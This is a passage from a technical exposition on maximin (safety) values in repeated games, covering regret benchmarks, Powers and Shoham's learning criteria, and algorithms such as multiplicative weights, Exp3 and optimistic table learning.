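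If the opponents have to randomise independently, they will sometimes choose differently. If they choose 0 with probabilities *p* and *q*, the player loses *pq* on average with action A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) with B. The product of these losses is *p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is no more than 1/4. A player who knows *p* and *q* can choose the action with the smaller expected loss. The opponents do the most harm by choosing *p* = *q* = 1/2, which makes the expected loss 1/4 for both actions. The lowest expected payoff that independent opponents can force on the player is therefore −1/4.

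The player still can't guarantee −1/4, because it doesn't know *p* and *q*. If it leans towards A, both opponents can choose 0, which requires neither randomness nor a shared coin. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that, against any fixed mixture, the opponents have a reply that is worst for the player and involves no randomising, so the maximin value is the same whether or not they can coordinate. With three players, the second half of the proof fails, because independent opponents may have no fixed strategies that cap the player's payoff at its maximin value.

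Powers and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the opponents can coordinate. This also makes the calculation easier, because the player can treat them as a single opponent who chooses a combination of actions. Linear programming then gives the maximin strategy and, as *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) notes, the coordinated punishment. For independent opponents, *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) shows that even a good approximation of the three-player minmax value is NP-hard to compute, so there is probably no efficient method for large games. The value can also be irrational when all the payoffs are whole numbers. One of the paper's games has only the payoffs 0, 1 and 2, and its minmax value is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.34.

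In a repeated game, it may be hard to tell which assumption applies. Opponents who start out independent can use their own past moves as a source of shared randomness. This helps them only if the player receives an imperfect signal of those moves, which lets them build up a way to coordinate secretly during play. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies this possibility, following earlier work by Gossner and Tomala. A player who counted on −1/4 could then receive a payoff closer to −1/2.

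### Private information

The maximin and minmax values can also differ in a two-player game if one player knows something about the payoffs that the other doesn't. The informed player has to decide how far to use its knowledge, because its actions may reveal it. Aumann and Maschler showed in the 1960s that the two values are still equal if only one player has private information and payoffs are long-run averages. If both players have private information, the values can differ even for long-run averages.

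Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, found that one-sided information is enough to make the values differ for other payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour. In their example, a fair coin selects state 1 or state 2, and only the informed player sees the result. The two players then take turns choosing left or right forever. The opponent pays the informed player the following amounts.

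| What happens in the long run | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **The opponent keeps returning to left** | −1 | 2 |
| **The opponent stops choosing left, but the informed player keeps returning to it** | −2 | 1 |
| **Both players stop choosing left** | 0 | 0 |

If the informed player uses its knowledge openly, playing left in state 2 and right in state 1, the opponent soon works out the state. The opponent then plays right in state 2 and loses 1, and plays left in state 1 and wins 1, so the informed player averages 0. Ignoring the information and always playing right also guarantees only 0. The informed player does best by revealing part of what it knows. In state 2, it tosses a coin to decide whether to play left forever or right forever, and in state 1 it always plays right. With probability 1/4, the opponent sees left and loses at least 1. Otherwise, the opponent thinks state 1 is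 twice as likely as state 2, and the informed player's expected payoff is at least 0 whatever the opponent does. This strategy guarantees 1/4, and Castellon Koltun and colleagues prove that no strategy guarantees more.

The opponent has no strategy that holds the informed player to 1/4. If the informed player knows the opponent's strategy, it can play right until it is nearly certain whether the opponent will keep returning to left. If the opponent will, the informed player continues with right and earns −1 or 2, which averages 1/2. If the opponent won't, the informed player switches to left in state 2 only and earns 0 or 1, which also averages 1/2. The minmax value is therefore at least 1/2, twice the maximin value. Both values stay the same if left counts only when a player chooses it in more than a tenth of its moves, so the gap does not depend on players who choose left ever more rarely.

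The informed player's guarantee still holds, as in the three-player game. Unlike in that game, two players who each reason correctly about the worst case can arrive at different numbers, depending on who has to commit first.

### What "safe" means here

Despite the name "safety value", the guarantee covers only the player's average payoff in the payoff table. Harm to other people counts only if the designer has included it in the payoffs. Even then, a good average can include severe losses in some rounds. Suppose a player has three actions. The first gives 10 or −8 depending on which of two columns the opponent chooses, the second gives the same payoffs with the columns reversed, and the third always gives 0. The maximin strategy is to choose between the first two actions with equal probability, which earns 1 on average but loses 8 in about half the rounds. A player who can't tolerate even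 one loss of 8 should choose the third action instead, or replace −8 in the table with a much more negative number.

The maximin value may itself be unacceptably low. If an opponent can make the player lose 100 in every round whatever the player does, the maximin value is −100, and an agent that loses 100 per round still achieves it.

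## Why measure a learning agent against the maximin value?

Researchers measure learning agents against the maximin value because it is the highest payoff an agent can guarantee against every opponent, and because it depends only on the agent's own payoffs. An agent can still do badly even if it reaches this value.

Suppose an agent averages 0.7 per round over a long game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the maximin value is 1. The agent could have averaged at least 1 against any opponent, so its own choices caused the shortfall. A benchmark of 1.1 would be too high, because no agent can average more than 1 against an opponent who always defects. The maximin value depends only on the agent's payoffs, so a designer can calculate it without knowing anything about the opponent.

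By this argument, the maximin value is the highest fixed payoff we can fairly demand of an agent. But a benchmark could also be higher when the opponent is friendly. This is reasonable to want, because an agent that averages 1 against tit-for-tat passes the maximin test even though it could have averaged 3. The main candidates for such a benchmark are the payoff of the best response to the actual opponent, the payoff of an equilibrium, and the payoff of the best single action in hindsight. None of these is lower than the maximin value.

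### The best response to the actual opponent

Powers and colleagues use two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that no agent can always match the best response. Both opponents start by cooperating. The first defects forever once the agent defects, and the second defects forever once the agent *cooperates*. Always cooperating averages 3 against the first, and always defecting averages 4 against the second. But the agent doesn't know which opponent it faces, and either first move makes one of the two defect forever. After that mistake, the agent can average at most 1.

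Randomising the first move only spreads the expected loss across the two possible opponents. If the agent cooperates with probability 0.4 and afterwards plays as well as it can, its expected average is 1.8 against the opponent who punishes defection and 2.8 against the one who punishes cooperation. Each is 1.2 below what the best response would earn, and any other probability makes one of the shortfalls larger. However, the agent can secure the maximin value of 1 against either opponent.

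These opponents never forgive, but an agent may also be unable to learn the best response to a more forgiving one. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* for partners they call open-ended. If an agent commits to one action forever, its long-run average payoff against such a partner does not depend on what happened before, so early mistakes do no lasting harm. Fictitious play, a learning rule that plays the best response to the frequencies of the other player's past actions, is open-ended in every game where both players receive the same payoffs.

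Loftin and Oliehoek measure the agent by its adaptive regret. This is the long-run average that the best fixed action would have earned if the agent had played it from the start, with the partner reacting to it, minus the average that the agent earns. Their game gives each player the same *N* actions. Both earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. They prove that for any *N* of at least 3, any learning algorithm and any δ between 0 and (*N* − 2)/*N*, there is an open-ended partner against which the adaptive regret is at least

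$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2.$$

Since δ can be as small as we like, this is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows.

The proof depends on whether the algorithm ever settles on one action. Suppose it always does. The partner plays at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner rewards only the action the algorithm was least likely to settle on, by playing that action in the round after the agent plays it. After any other action, the partner keeps playing at random. The agent has probably settled on one of these other actions, so it earns 1/*N* on average and never plays the action that would let it earn 1.

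Suppose that the algorithm never stops exploring. The partner, who knows the algorithm, calculates how long the agent is likely to stay with its current action. The partner plays at random for that long, and would then match the action for as long as the agent kept playing it. Any action would earn 1 in the long run if the agent stayed with it, but the agent nearly always switches before the matching starts and again averages about 1/*N*. Some algorithms may either settle or explore forever, depending on chance, and the formula above is a weaker bound that covers these too.

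In this game, the maximin value is 1/*N*, and the partner's punishing strategy is to play at random. An agent can therefore be sure of its maximin value but not much more, even with a partner who would eventually cooperate on any action the agent stuck with.

The theorem has a gap because, against an algorithm that might either settle or explore forever, the partner may need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable agent could avoid adaptive regret against every computable open-ended partner. The gap doesn't affect algorithms that always settle or always explore, which they say include most in the literature.

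Liu and colleagues investigated in 2026 what one would have to assume to avoid such results. Their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, compares the agent with the best alternative strategy from some permitted set *C*, and takes into account how the opponent would have reacted to that alternative. Let *U*ₜ(π, σ) be the agent's expected total payoff over the first *t* rounds when it uses strategy π and the opponent uses σ. In terms of payoffs, the regret after *T* rounds is

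$$R_T = \max_{\hat\pi \in C} U_T(\hat\pi, \sigma) - U_T(\pi, \sigma).$$

An agent learns successfully if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so that its regret per round shrinks to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that in three situations an opponent can make total regret grow in proportion to *T*, whatever the agent does.

Two of these situations involve alternatives that are too powerful. In a guessing game, the opponent places a coin heads up or tails up, and the agent guesses which. An opponent who knows the agent's algorithm can always choose the side that the agent is less likely to guess, so the agent is wrong at least half the time. If the alternative strategy may change completely from round to round, some strategy guesses right every time, and the regret is at least *T*/2. Forbidding changes doesn't help if the alternative has a perfect memory, because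 a fixed rule can then use the length of the history to prescribe a different guess for each round.

In the remaining situation, the opponent's memory is too precise. Liu and colleagues give the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma two extra opening moves. In round two, the opponent copies the agent's first action if it opened with one of these moves, and does the opposite if it opened with the other. It then repeats its round-two move forever. If the agent's algorithm is more likely to start by cooperating, the opponent picks the opening that leads to doing the opposite, and otherwise it picks the one that leads to copying. Either way, it ends up defecting forever with probability at least 1/2, so the agent averages at most 2.5 in the long run, whereas the right fixed action would have averaged at least 3. This opponent never looks back more than one round, so assuming that opponents have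 short memories is not enough.

Regret per round can shrink to zero if the alternative strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponent have memories that fade exponentially, so that once the last few rounds are fixed, earlier events can barely change the probability of any action. The fading-memory condition also requires that any action the opponent might take after one history is possible after every other history. That excludes tit-for-tat, though not a version of it that occasionally moves at random. Even under these conditions, Liu and colleagues' general method relies on a solver for a difficult optimisation problem, and their more practical method for this measure also needs opponents who change their strategies slowly. An agent can't make its opponents satisfy such conditions, but it doesn't need to do so to secure its maximin value.

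### The payoff of an equilibrium

An agent that can't learn its opponent's strategy might assume that the two of them will end up in a Nash equilibrium, and take the equilibrium payoff as its benchmark. This payoff is never below the maximin value. Let (*x*\*, *y*\*) be an equilibrium, let *x*ᴹ be a maximin strategy, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the agent's expected payoff. Then, as *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* shows,

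$$u(x^*, y^*) \;\ge\; u(x^M, y^*) \;\ge\; v.$$

The maximin strategy earns at least *v* against any opponent strategy, including *y*\*. The agent's equilibrium strategy is a best response to *y*\*, so it earns at least as much against *y*\* as the maximin strategy does, and therefore at least *v*. The same argument applies to equilibria of the repeated game.

However, as in Aumann's game, an equilibrium strategy may earn less than its equilibrium payoff if the opponent deviates from the equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, the row player goes to the opera with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3. The row player earns 2/3 on average, which is its maximin value. But if the column player always goes to the football, the row player's equilibrium strategy earns only 1/3 on average. The column player loses nothing by this change, because it earns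 2/3 on average at either event. The row player's maximin strategy would still earn 2/3 on average.

The Battle of the Sexes also has two equilibria in which the players always meet, either at the opera or at the football. Both give the row player more than 2/3, but the strategy it plays in each guarantees it only 0. If the row player expects to meet at the opera and the column player expects to meet at the football, both earn 0.

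An equilibrium also depends on the opponent's payoffs, which the agent may not know. Suppose meeting at the football were worth 4 to the column player instead of 2. In the mixed equilibrium, the row player would then go to the opera with probability 4/5. It would still earn 2/3 on average, but its strategy would guarantee only 1/5, even though its own payoffs had not changed.

Game theorists have long debated how to play games where the equilibrium payoff is no higher than what the maximin strategy guarantees. In *Maximin equilibrium*, Ismail (2014) gives an example equivalent to one that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed in 1972.

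| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **B** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses A with probability 3/4, the column player chooses A with probability 1/2, and they earn 3 and 4 on average, respectively. Their maximin strategies guarantee the same amounts. The row player's equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2, so a row player who uses it takes a risk for no extra reward.

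According to Ismail, John Harsanyi recommended the maximin strategies for such games in 1966, while Aumann and Maschler wrote that they did not know what to recommend but that the maximin strategies seemed preferable. Aumann and Maschler's 1972 article, *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, also gives examples meant to cast doubt on the usual view that minimax play is satisfactory in two-player zero-sum games with several moves. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* recounts that by 1985 Aumann found it hard to see why anyone would play the equilibrium strategies when they offer no more than the maximin strategies guarantee.

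If the column player uses its maximin strategy, which chooses A with probability 1/4, the row player can average 4 instead of 3 by always choosing B. The column player has a similar incentive, so two players who expect each other to play maximin both have a reason to deviate from it.

Ismail shows another weakness by giving each player a third action, "trick". A player who chooses trick always gets 0, and an opponent who chose A or B loses a small amount ε. No column player who expected to get 4 would choose trick, but adding it lowers the row player's maximin value from 3 to 0 and makes trick the row player's maximin strategy. The old equilibrium remains, and still gives the row player 3 and the column player 4. The maximin value is easy to calculate and hard to dispute because it ignores the opponent's payoffs, but for the same reason, a threat no sensible opponent would carry out can make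 the benchmark very easy to meet.

But players can sometimes earn more by using maximin strategies than by playing an equilibrium. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* constructs a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium, which pays each player 5.75. The equilibrium strategy guarantees a player only 2.5, while the maximin strategy guarantees 5.5. If both players use the maximin strategy, each earns 6.125.

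In a repeated game, there may be no single equilibrium payoff to use as a benchmark. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, permanent defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both equilibria, with payoffs of 1 and 3 respectively. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, add that players of a complex game can't consider every available strategy, so equilibria are a poor guide to what they will or should do. They mention a 2005 rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with equal probability, but the winners of such tournaments try to predict their opponents instead.

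In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is also the maximin strategy, so the tournament is equally an argument against always playing maximin. The maximin value can still serve as a minimum for an agent's payoff, because a player can try to outguess its opponent and go back to random moves if it starts to lose.

### The best single action in hindsight

An agent can also judge itself by looking back at the opponent's moves. If the agent played *a*ₜ in round *t* and the opponent played *b*ₜ, the agent's external regret after *T* rounds is

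$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

The first sum is what the agent would have earned by playing the same action *a* in every round against the opponent's actual moves. Some algorithms bring external regret per round to zero against every opponent, without knowing the opponent's payoffs. This is a stronger guarantee than earning the maximin value, because the best fixed action in hindsight always averages at least that value and can average more. If an opponent in Matching Pennies shows heads 70% of the time, the row player earns 0.4 per round by always showing heads and 0 by tossing a fair coin.

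External regret therefore does very well on the criteria that favour the maximin value. Its weakness is that it treats the opponent's moves as fixed, when a different action might have led the opponent to move differently. Powers and Shoham illustrate this with a tit-for-tat opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Since defecting earns one point more than cooperating against any move, the agent's external regret is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Over 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two simplest strategies compare as follows.

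| | Total payoff | External regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| **Always defect** | 1,003 | 0 |

The agent has to defect in nearly every round to bring its regret per round down to zero, which earns it about 1 per round instead of 3. Policy regret is the more sensible measure here. An agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat has a policy regret of only 1, because it could have done better only by defecting in the last round. But Liu and colleagues proved that no agent can keep policy regret low against every opponent.

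The problem isn't limited to tit-for-tat. Shoham and colleagues give an example in which the opponent simply learns from experience.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player one point more than Up, whatever the column player chooses. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player learns to choose Left, and the row player earns 2. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and the row player earns 3. The row player then has an external regret of 1 per round, even though teaching the column player to choose Right benefits them both. Its payoff of 3 is above its maximin value of 2, so by that standard it has done well.

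An agent measured against the maximin value can still cooperate with its opponent or teach it, as long as the agent's average payoff doesn't fall below that value. Low external regret is a stronger guarantee, but it can rule out the behaviour that earns the highest payoff against an opponent who reacts to the agent's moves.

| Benchmark | Can an agent achieve it against every opponent? | What does it depend on? |
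|---|---|---|
| **Maximin value** | Yes, and no higher fixed number | The agent's payoffs |
| **Best response to the actual opponent** | No | The agent's payoffs and the opponent's strategy |
| **Equilibrium payoff** | Not if it is above the maximin value | Both players' payoffs, and which equilibrium they play |
| **Best single action in hindsight** | Yes, in the long run | The agent's payoffs and the opponent's moves |

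### How safety became a criterion

Shoham and colleagues trace proposals for judging learning rules back to David Blackwell in 1956 and James Hannan in 1957. Hannan's work began the study of what is now called regret. Powers and colleagues treat two criteria that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed in 1995 as typical of this tradition. The first, safety, requires a learning rule to guarantee at least the game's minimax payoff, which in two-player games is the maximin value. The second, consistency, applies when the opponent draws its actions independently from a fixed distribution, and requires the rule to do at least as well as the best response to the observed frequencies of those actions. Fudenberg and Levine also defined universal consistency, which drops this condition on the opponent. It is equivalent to having no external regret in the long run, and it implies both safety and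 consistency.

When AI researchers began to propose their own criteria for learning agents, they did not include safety. Powers and colleagues believe that Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso were the first in AI to propose such criteria, in 2002. Their first criterion, rationality, requires that if the other players' strategies converge to stationary ones, the learner converges to a stationary best response. Their second, convergence, requires that the learner always ends up with a stationary strategy. Since no learner can converge against every opponent without giving up rationality, Bowling and Veloso required convergence only in self-play, when the opponent uses the same algorithm.

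An algorithm can meet both criteria and still earn very little against an opponent that keeps changing its behaviour. Powers and colleagues call this a practical danger, because other researchers had already designed a strategy to exploit learners that improve in small steps. Powers and Shoham also object that the criteria prescribe how an agent should play instead of what it should earn. For example, convergence rules out taking turns daring in Chicken, even if doing so gives a high payoff.

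Powers and Shoham's own criteria concern only payoffs. For any margin ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, the agent must meet three requirements with probability at least 1 − δ after some number of rounds *T*₀. *T*₀ may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes in the payoff table and the largest difference between payoffs.

Targeted optimality applies when the opponent belongs to a set the designer chose in advance, such as all stationary opponents. The agent's average payoff must then be at least *V*_BR − ε, where *V*_BR is the expected average payoff of the best response to the actual opponent.

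Compatibility requires the agent's average payoff in self-play to be at least *V*_selfPlay − ε, where *V*_selfPlay is the lowest payoff the agent receives in any Nash equilibrium that is Pareto efficient among the equilibria.

Safety applies against every opponent. The average payoff must be at least *V*_security − ε, where *V*_security is the maximin value.

The designer has to guess what opponents the agent will meet, and safety limits the damage if the guess is wrong. The margin ε lets the agent explore. If the maximin value is 1, an agent that earns nothing in the first 100 rounds and 1 in every later round has an average payoff over all rounds so far of at least 0.99 from round 10,000 onwards.

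Compatibility turned out to be a weak requirement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stage game's only equilibrium gives each player 1, which is also the maximin value, so two copies of an algorithm could defect forever and still pass. The requirement also adds nothing in Chicken, where each player's worst equilibrium gives them the maximin value of 1. It does add something in the Battle of the Sexes, because both equilibria in which the players meet are better for both of them than the mixed one. The agent must therefore get at least 1 in self-play, compared with a maximin value of 2/3.

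In 2007, Powers and colleagues replaced compatibility with auto-compatibility, which requires the average payoffs in self-play to be Pareto efficient among the game's outcomes. Two copies that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma now fail, because both could earn more by cooperating. If one copy always cooperates and the other always defects, the outcome is Pareto efficient, but the safety requirement excludes it because the cooperating copy would earn 0.

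Powers and colleagues also extended the criteria to more than two players, under the name guarded optimality. They divide the players into those who use the algorithm, those who belong to the target set, and all others, who may do anything. They then consider the payoffs that the users could enforce together, whatever the unrestricted players did, with every user receiving at least its security value. After an initial period of experimentation, and with probability at least 1 − δ, no such combination may improve on the users' actual payoffs by more than ε. With two players, guarded optimality is equivalent to targeted optimality, auto-compatibility and safety combined.

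The experimentation period accounts for the two opponents who never forgive. After an irreversible mistake, an agent needs to achieve only the best payoff that is still possible. Powers and colleagues deliberately did not require agents to have no external regret, because this can conflict with the best response to an opponent who adapts and with efficient self-play. They concede that safety has a drawback too, since an opponent who knows that an agent will always secure its maximin value can bully it in Chicken by always daring. They also assume that every player knows the payoff table from the start.

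## Can an agent secure the value without knowing the payoffs?

An agent can secure its maximin value in the long run without knowing the payoff table in advance, even if it never sees the opponent's moves and observes only its own payoff after each round. It earns less than the value while it learns, and the known methods differ in how much less and in what the agent has to observe.

Safety regret measures this shortfall. If the agent earns *r*ₜ in round *t*, its safety regret after *T* rounds is

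$$T v - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

An agent that knows and plays its maximin strategy has an expected safety regret of at most zero. For an agent that has to learn, the regret's growth rate matters most. If the regret grows in proportion to *T*, say as 0.1*T*, the agent's average payoff stays 0.1 below *v*. If it grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than *T*, the shortfall per round shrinks to zero. For example, a safety regret of √*T* is 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round). Safety regret can also be negative, because a weak opponent may let the agent earn more than *v*.

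### From external regret to the maximin value

The agent doesn't have to estimate *v* or look for a maximin strategy. It only has to keep its external regret low. Suppose the opponent has played column *j* in a fraction *ȳ*ⱼ of the rounds. These fractions form a mixed strategy, however the opponent chose its moves. The best fixed action would therefore have averaged

$$\max_i \sum_j a_{ij}\,\bar y_j \;\ge\; \min_y \max_i \sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j \;=\; v.$$

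The inequality holds because the opponent's fractions are one of the mixtures covered by the minimum. The minimum is the minmax value, which equals *v* by the minimax theorem. The agent's own average is below that of the best fixed action by its external regret per round, so

$$\text{average payoff} \;\ge\; v - \frac{\text{external regret}}{T}.$$

Suppose the column player in the Battle of the Sexes went to the opera in 30% of the rounds. The row player would have averaged 0.6 by always going to the opera and 0.7 by always going to the football. If the column player had gone to the opera half the time, the averages would have been 1 and 0.5. Whatever the column player does, the larger of the two averages is at least 2/3, the row player's maximin value.

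In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove the same relation from the agent's side. A maximin strategy would have earned at least *v* per round against the opponent's moves, and a mixed strategy can't earn more than the best action in it. Safety regret is therefore never larger than external regret. Low external regret is more than the agent needs to secure *v*, and it can rule out cooperation with an opponent like tit-for-tat, but simple algorithms achieve it.

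### Multiplicative weights

One such algorithm is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. The agent starts by giving each of its *n* actions a weight of 1. In every round, it draws an action with probability proportional to the weights. It then sees the opponent's column *j*, works out the payoff *a*ᵢⱼ that each action *i* would have earned, and multiplies that action's weight by *e*^(η*a*ᵢⱼ), where η is a positive learning rate.

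Suppose η is 0.1 in the Battle of the Sexes. The row player starts by choosing each event with probability 1/2. If the column player goes to the opera, Opera would earn the row player 2 and Football nothing, so the weight of Opera rises to *e*^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and its probability to 0.55. If the column player then goes to the football, the weight of Football rises to *e*^0.1 ≈ 1.11, and the probability of Opera falls to 0.52.

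The regret bound comes from comparing two estimates of the final sum of the weights. Let *G*\* be the total that the best fixed action would have earned, *G* the agent's expected total and *b* the range of the payoffs. The best action ends with a weight of *e*^(η*G*\*), so the sum is at least that large. The sum starts at *n*, and each round multiplies it by the average of *e*^(η*a*ᵢⱼ) under the agent's probabilities. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, this average is at most *e*^(η*g* + η²*b*²/8), where *g* is the agent's expected payoff in that round. Taking logarithms gives

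$$\eta G^* \le \ln n + \eta G + \frac{\eta^2 b^2 T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G^* - G \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta b^2 T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if the agent learns too slowly, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to each round. Choosing η to make them equal gives a bound of

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{T \ln n}{2}}.$$

With two actions, *b* = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 118 points, so the expected shortfall is at most about 0.012 points per round. With 100 actions, this limit rises only to about 0.030, because the number of actions affects the bound only through its logarithm.

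The bound holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm and remembers every round, as long as it can't predict the agent's random draws. The margin for luck is the same as for a player who knows the game. In the Battle of the Sexes, the row player can be 99% sure of averaging at least 0.62 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.63 if it had known its maximin strategy from the start.

To choose η this way, the agent needs to know *T*. If it doesn't, it can guess a length and restart with double the guess each time the game runs longer, which raises the bound by a factor of at most about 3.4.

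### Seeing only one's own payoff

Multiplicative weights requires the agent to find out what its other actions would have earned. An agent that sees only its own payoff can estimate this with Exp3, an algorithm that Peter Auer and three co-authors introduced in 1995. The agent divides the payoff it receives by the probability it had assigned to the action it chose. It uses the result as its payoff estimate for that action and zero as its estimate for each of the others, then updates the weights as before.

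Suppose the row player chooses Opera with probability 1/4 and meets the column player there. It earns 2 and credits Opera with 2/(1/4) = 8. If it had chosen Football, it would have credited Opera with 0. The average credit is 8/4 = 2, which is what Opera earns when the column player also chooses it, so the estimates are correct on average. But they vary a lot for actions the agent rarely chooses. The original version of Exp3 therefore also picks an action uniformly at random from time to time, so that no probability becomes too small.

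The external regret of Exp3 grows as √(*nT*), apart from logarithmic factors, so it depends on the number of actions *n* rather than on log *n*. Ito and colleagues use a refinement called Tsallis-INF, whose regret is at most 8√(*nT*) + 2 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.11 per round, about ten times the 0.012 for multiplicative weights. Tsallis-INF would need roughly 900,000 rounds to guarantee 0.012.

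In some games, an agent that sees the opponent's moves can secure the maximin value without observing its own payoffs. In a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same actions, and swapping their moves swaps the win and the loss. The maximin value is 0, and an agent breaks even if every pair of moves occurs as often as its mirror image. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz showed in 2010 that an agent can use this approach in repeated games. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) extends the result to symmetric zero-sum games with several states, where mimicking the opponent's actions separately in each state is enough. The mimicry has to be subtler than repeating the opponent's last move, because an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who expected this could win every round.

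### Learning the table with optimism

An agent can also try to learn the payoff table itself. Tossou and colleagues consider games in which each cell's payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1 with a fixed but unknown average. After every round, both players see both actions and both payoffs. If the players have reached a cell *N* times, the agent is confident that its true average payoff lies within

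$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the average observed so far, where δ is a small failure probability. With δ = 0.01, this margin is 0.30 after 100 visits and 0.03 after 10,000.

Any payoff table whose entries all lie within these margins is plausible. The agent takes the most favourable one, with every entry at the top of its interval, and solves the linear program to find its maximin strategy for that table. It plays this strategy for a whole epoch, which ends when the number of visits to any one cell has doubled. It then updates the intervals and solves the program again. In a two-by-two game of 10,000 rounds, there are at most 57 epochs.

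Suppose we halve the row player's payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes so that they lie between 0 and 1. Meeting at the opera is then worth 1, meeting at the football is worth 1/2, and the maximin value is 1/3. The row player has estimated every cell correctly, but its margin for meeting at the football is still 0.3, while the other margins are negligible. It adds this margin to its estimate, so it treats meeting at the football as worth 0.8 and goes to the opera with probability 0.44. It earns 0.44 on average if the column player goes to the opera, which is more than its maximin value, but only 0.28 if the column player goes to the football. However, each meeting at the football shrinks the margin that caused this shortfall.

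Optimism works against any opponent. As long as the true table is plausible, the optimistic value is at least *v*. The agent can earn less than the payoffs in the optimistic table only in cells with wide intervals, and each visit to such a cell narrows its interval. An opponent can keep the agent from learning a cell's payoff by avoiding that cell, but then the agent's error about it does not reduce the agent's earnings. Minimax-Q, by contrast, requires the players to try every pair of actions infinitely often.

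The shortfall in a round is on average at most about twice the cell's margin, which shrinks as 1/√*N*. The total shortfall therefore grows as √*T*, and Tossou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, safety regret is of this order up to logarithmic factors. However, the constants are large. With δ = 0.1 in a two-by-two game, their bound on the shortfall is 0.6 per round after 10,000 rounds, which is too large to be useful when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After a million rounds, the bound is about 0.07.

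Ito and colleagues note that a similar optimistic algorithm from 2021 has a weaker worst-case bound than standard algorithms that ignore the opponent's moves, because its bound depends on the number of cells in the table instead of the number of the agent's actions. But an agent that learns the table can also use it for other purposes, as Tossou and colleagues do to find a bargain between two copies of their algorithm.

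### Regret that grows only logarithmically

External regret of order √*T* is in general the best possible, even in simple games. Ito and colleagues showed in February 2026 that an agent can do better if it accepts a lower benchmark, the pure-strategy maximin value:

$$v_{\text{pure}} = \max_i \min_j a_{ij}.$$

The pure-strategy maximin value is the most the agent can guarantee without randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, it equals the maximin value. In Aumann's game, where the top row gives the agent 2 or 4 and the bottom row 6 or 0, it is 2, while the maximin value is 3. Over *T* rounds, pure-strategy maximin regret is *T* times the pure-strategy maximin value, minus the agent's expected total payoff.

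The opponent may be any adaptive player, and the agent sees only its own payoff, which may be noisy. Ito and colleagues show that Tsallis-INF has two kinds of bound in this setting, depending on the agent's payoffs.

In some games, randomising raises the agent's guarantee by some amount Δ per round. The agent's total payoff falls short of *Tv* by at most 8√(*nT*) + 2, while *Tv* exceeds the easier benchmark by Δ*T*. Since Δ*T* grows faster than √*T*, the regret against the easier benchmark never exceeds a constant, 16*n*/Δ + 2. With payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, this constant is 98 in Aumann's game, and the agent's expected total is guaranteed to exceed the benchmark after about 1,200 rounds. Any algorithm with the same bound on external regret would achieve this, so the result is little evidence of how well the algorithm learns.

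The second kind of bound is more surprising. Suppose some cell of the agent's table is a strict equilibrium of the zero-sum game, meaning that the agent would earn less if it changed its row and more if the opponent changed its column. The two benchmarks are then equal. The regret is of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c}\sum_{i}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i},$$

where Δᵢ is what the agent would lose by switching to row *i*, the sum covers all the other rows, and Δ*c* is the least it would gain from a change of column.

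Chicken has such a cell, in which the agent yields and the opponent dares. If the opponent always dares, yielding earns 1 and daring earns 0, so the agent soon learns to yield. To keep the agent unsure which action is better, the opponent would have to yield about a third of the time. Both of the agent's actions would then earn 4/3 on average, more than the maximin value of 1. The opponent can cause an external regret of √*T* this way, but the agent's extra payoffs outweigh the losses from its uncertainty, so its regret against the maximin value grows only with log *T*.

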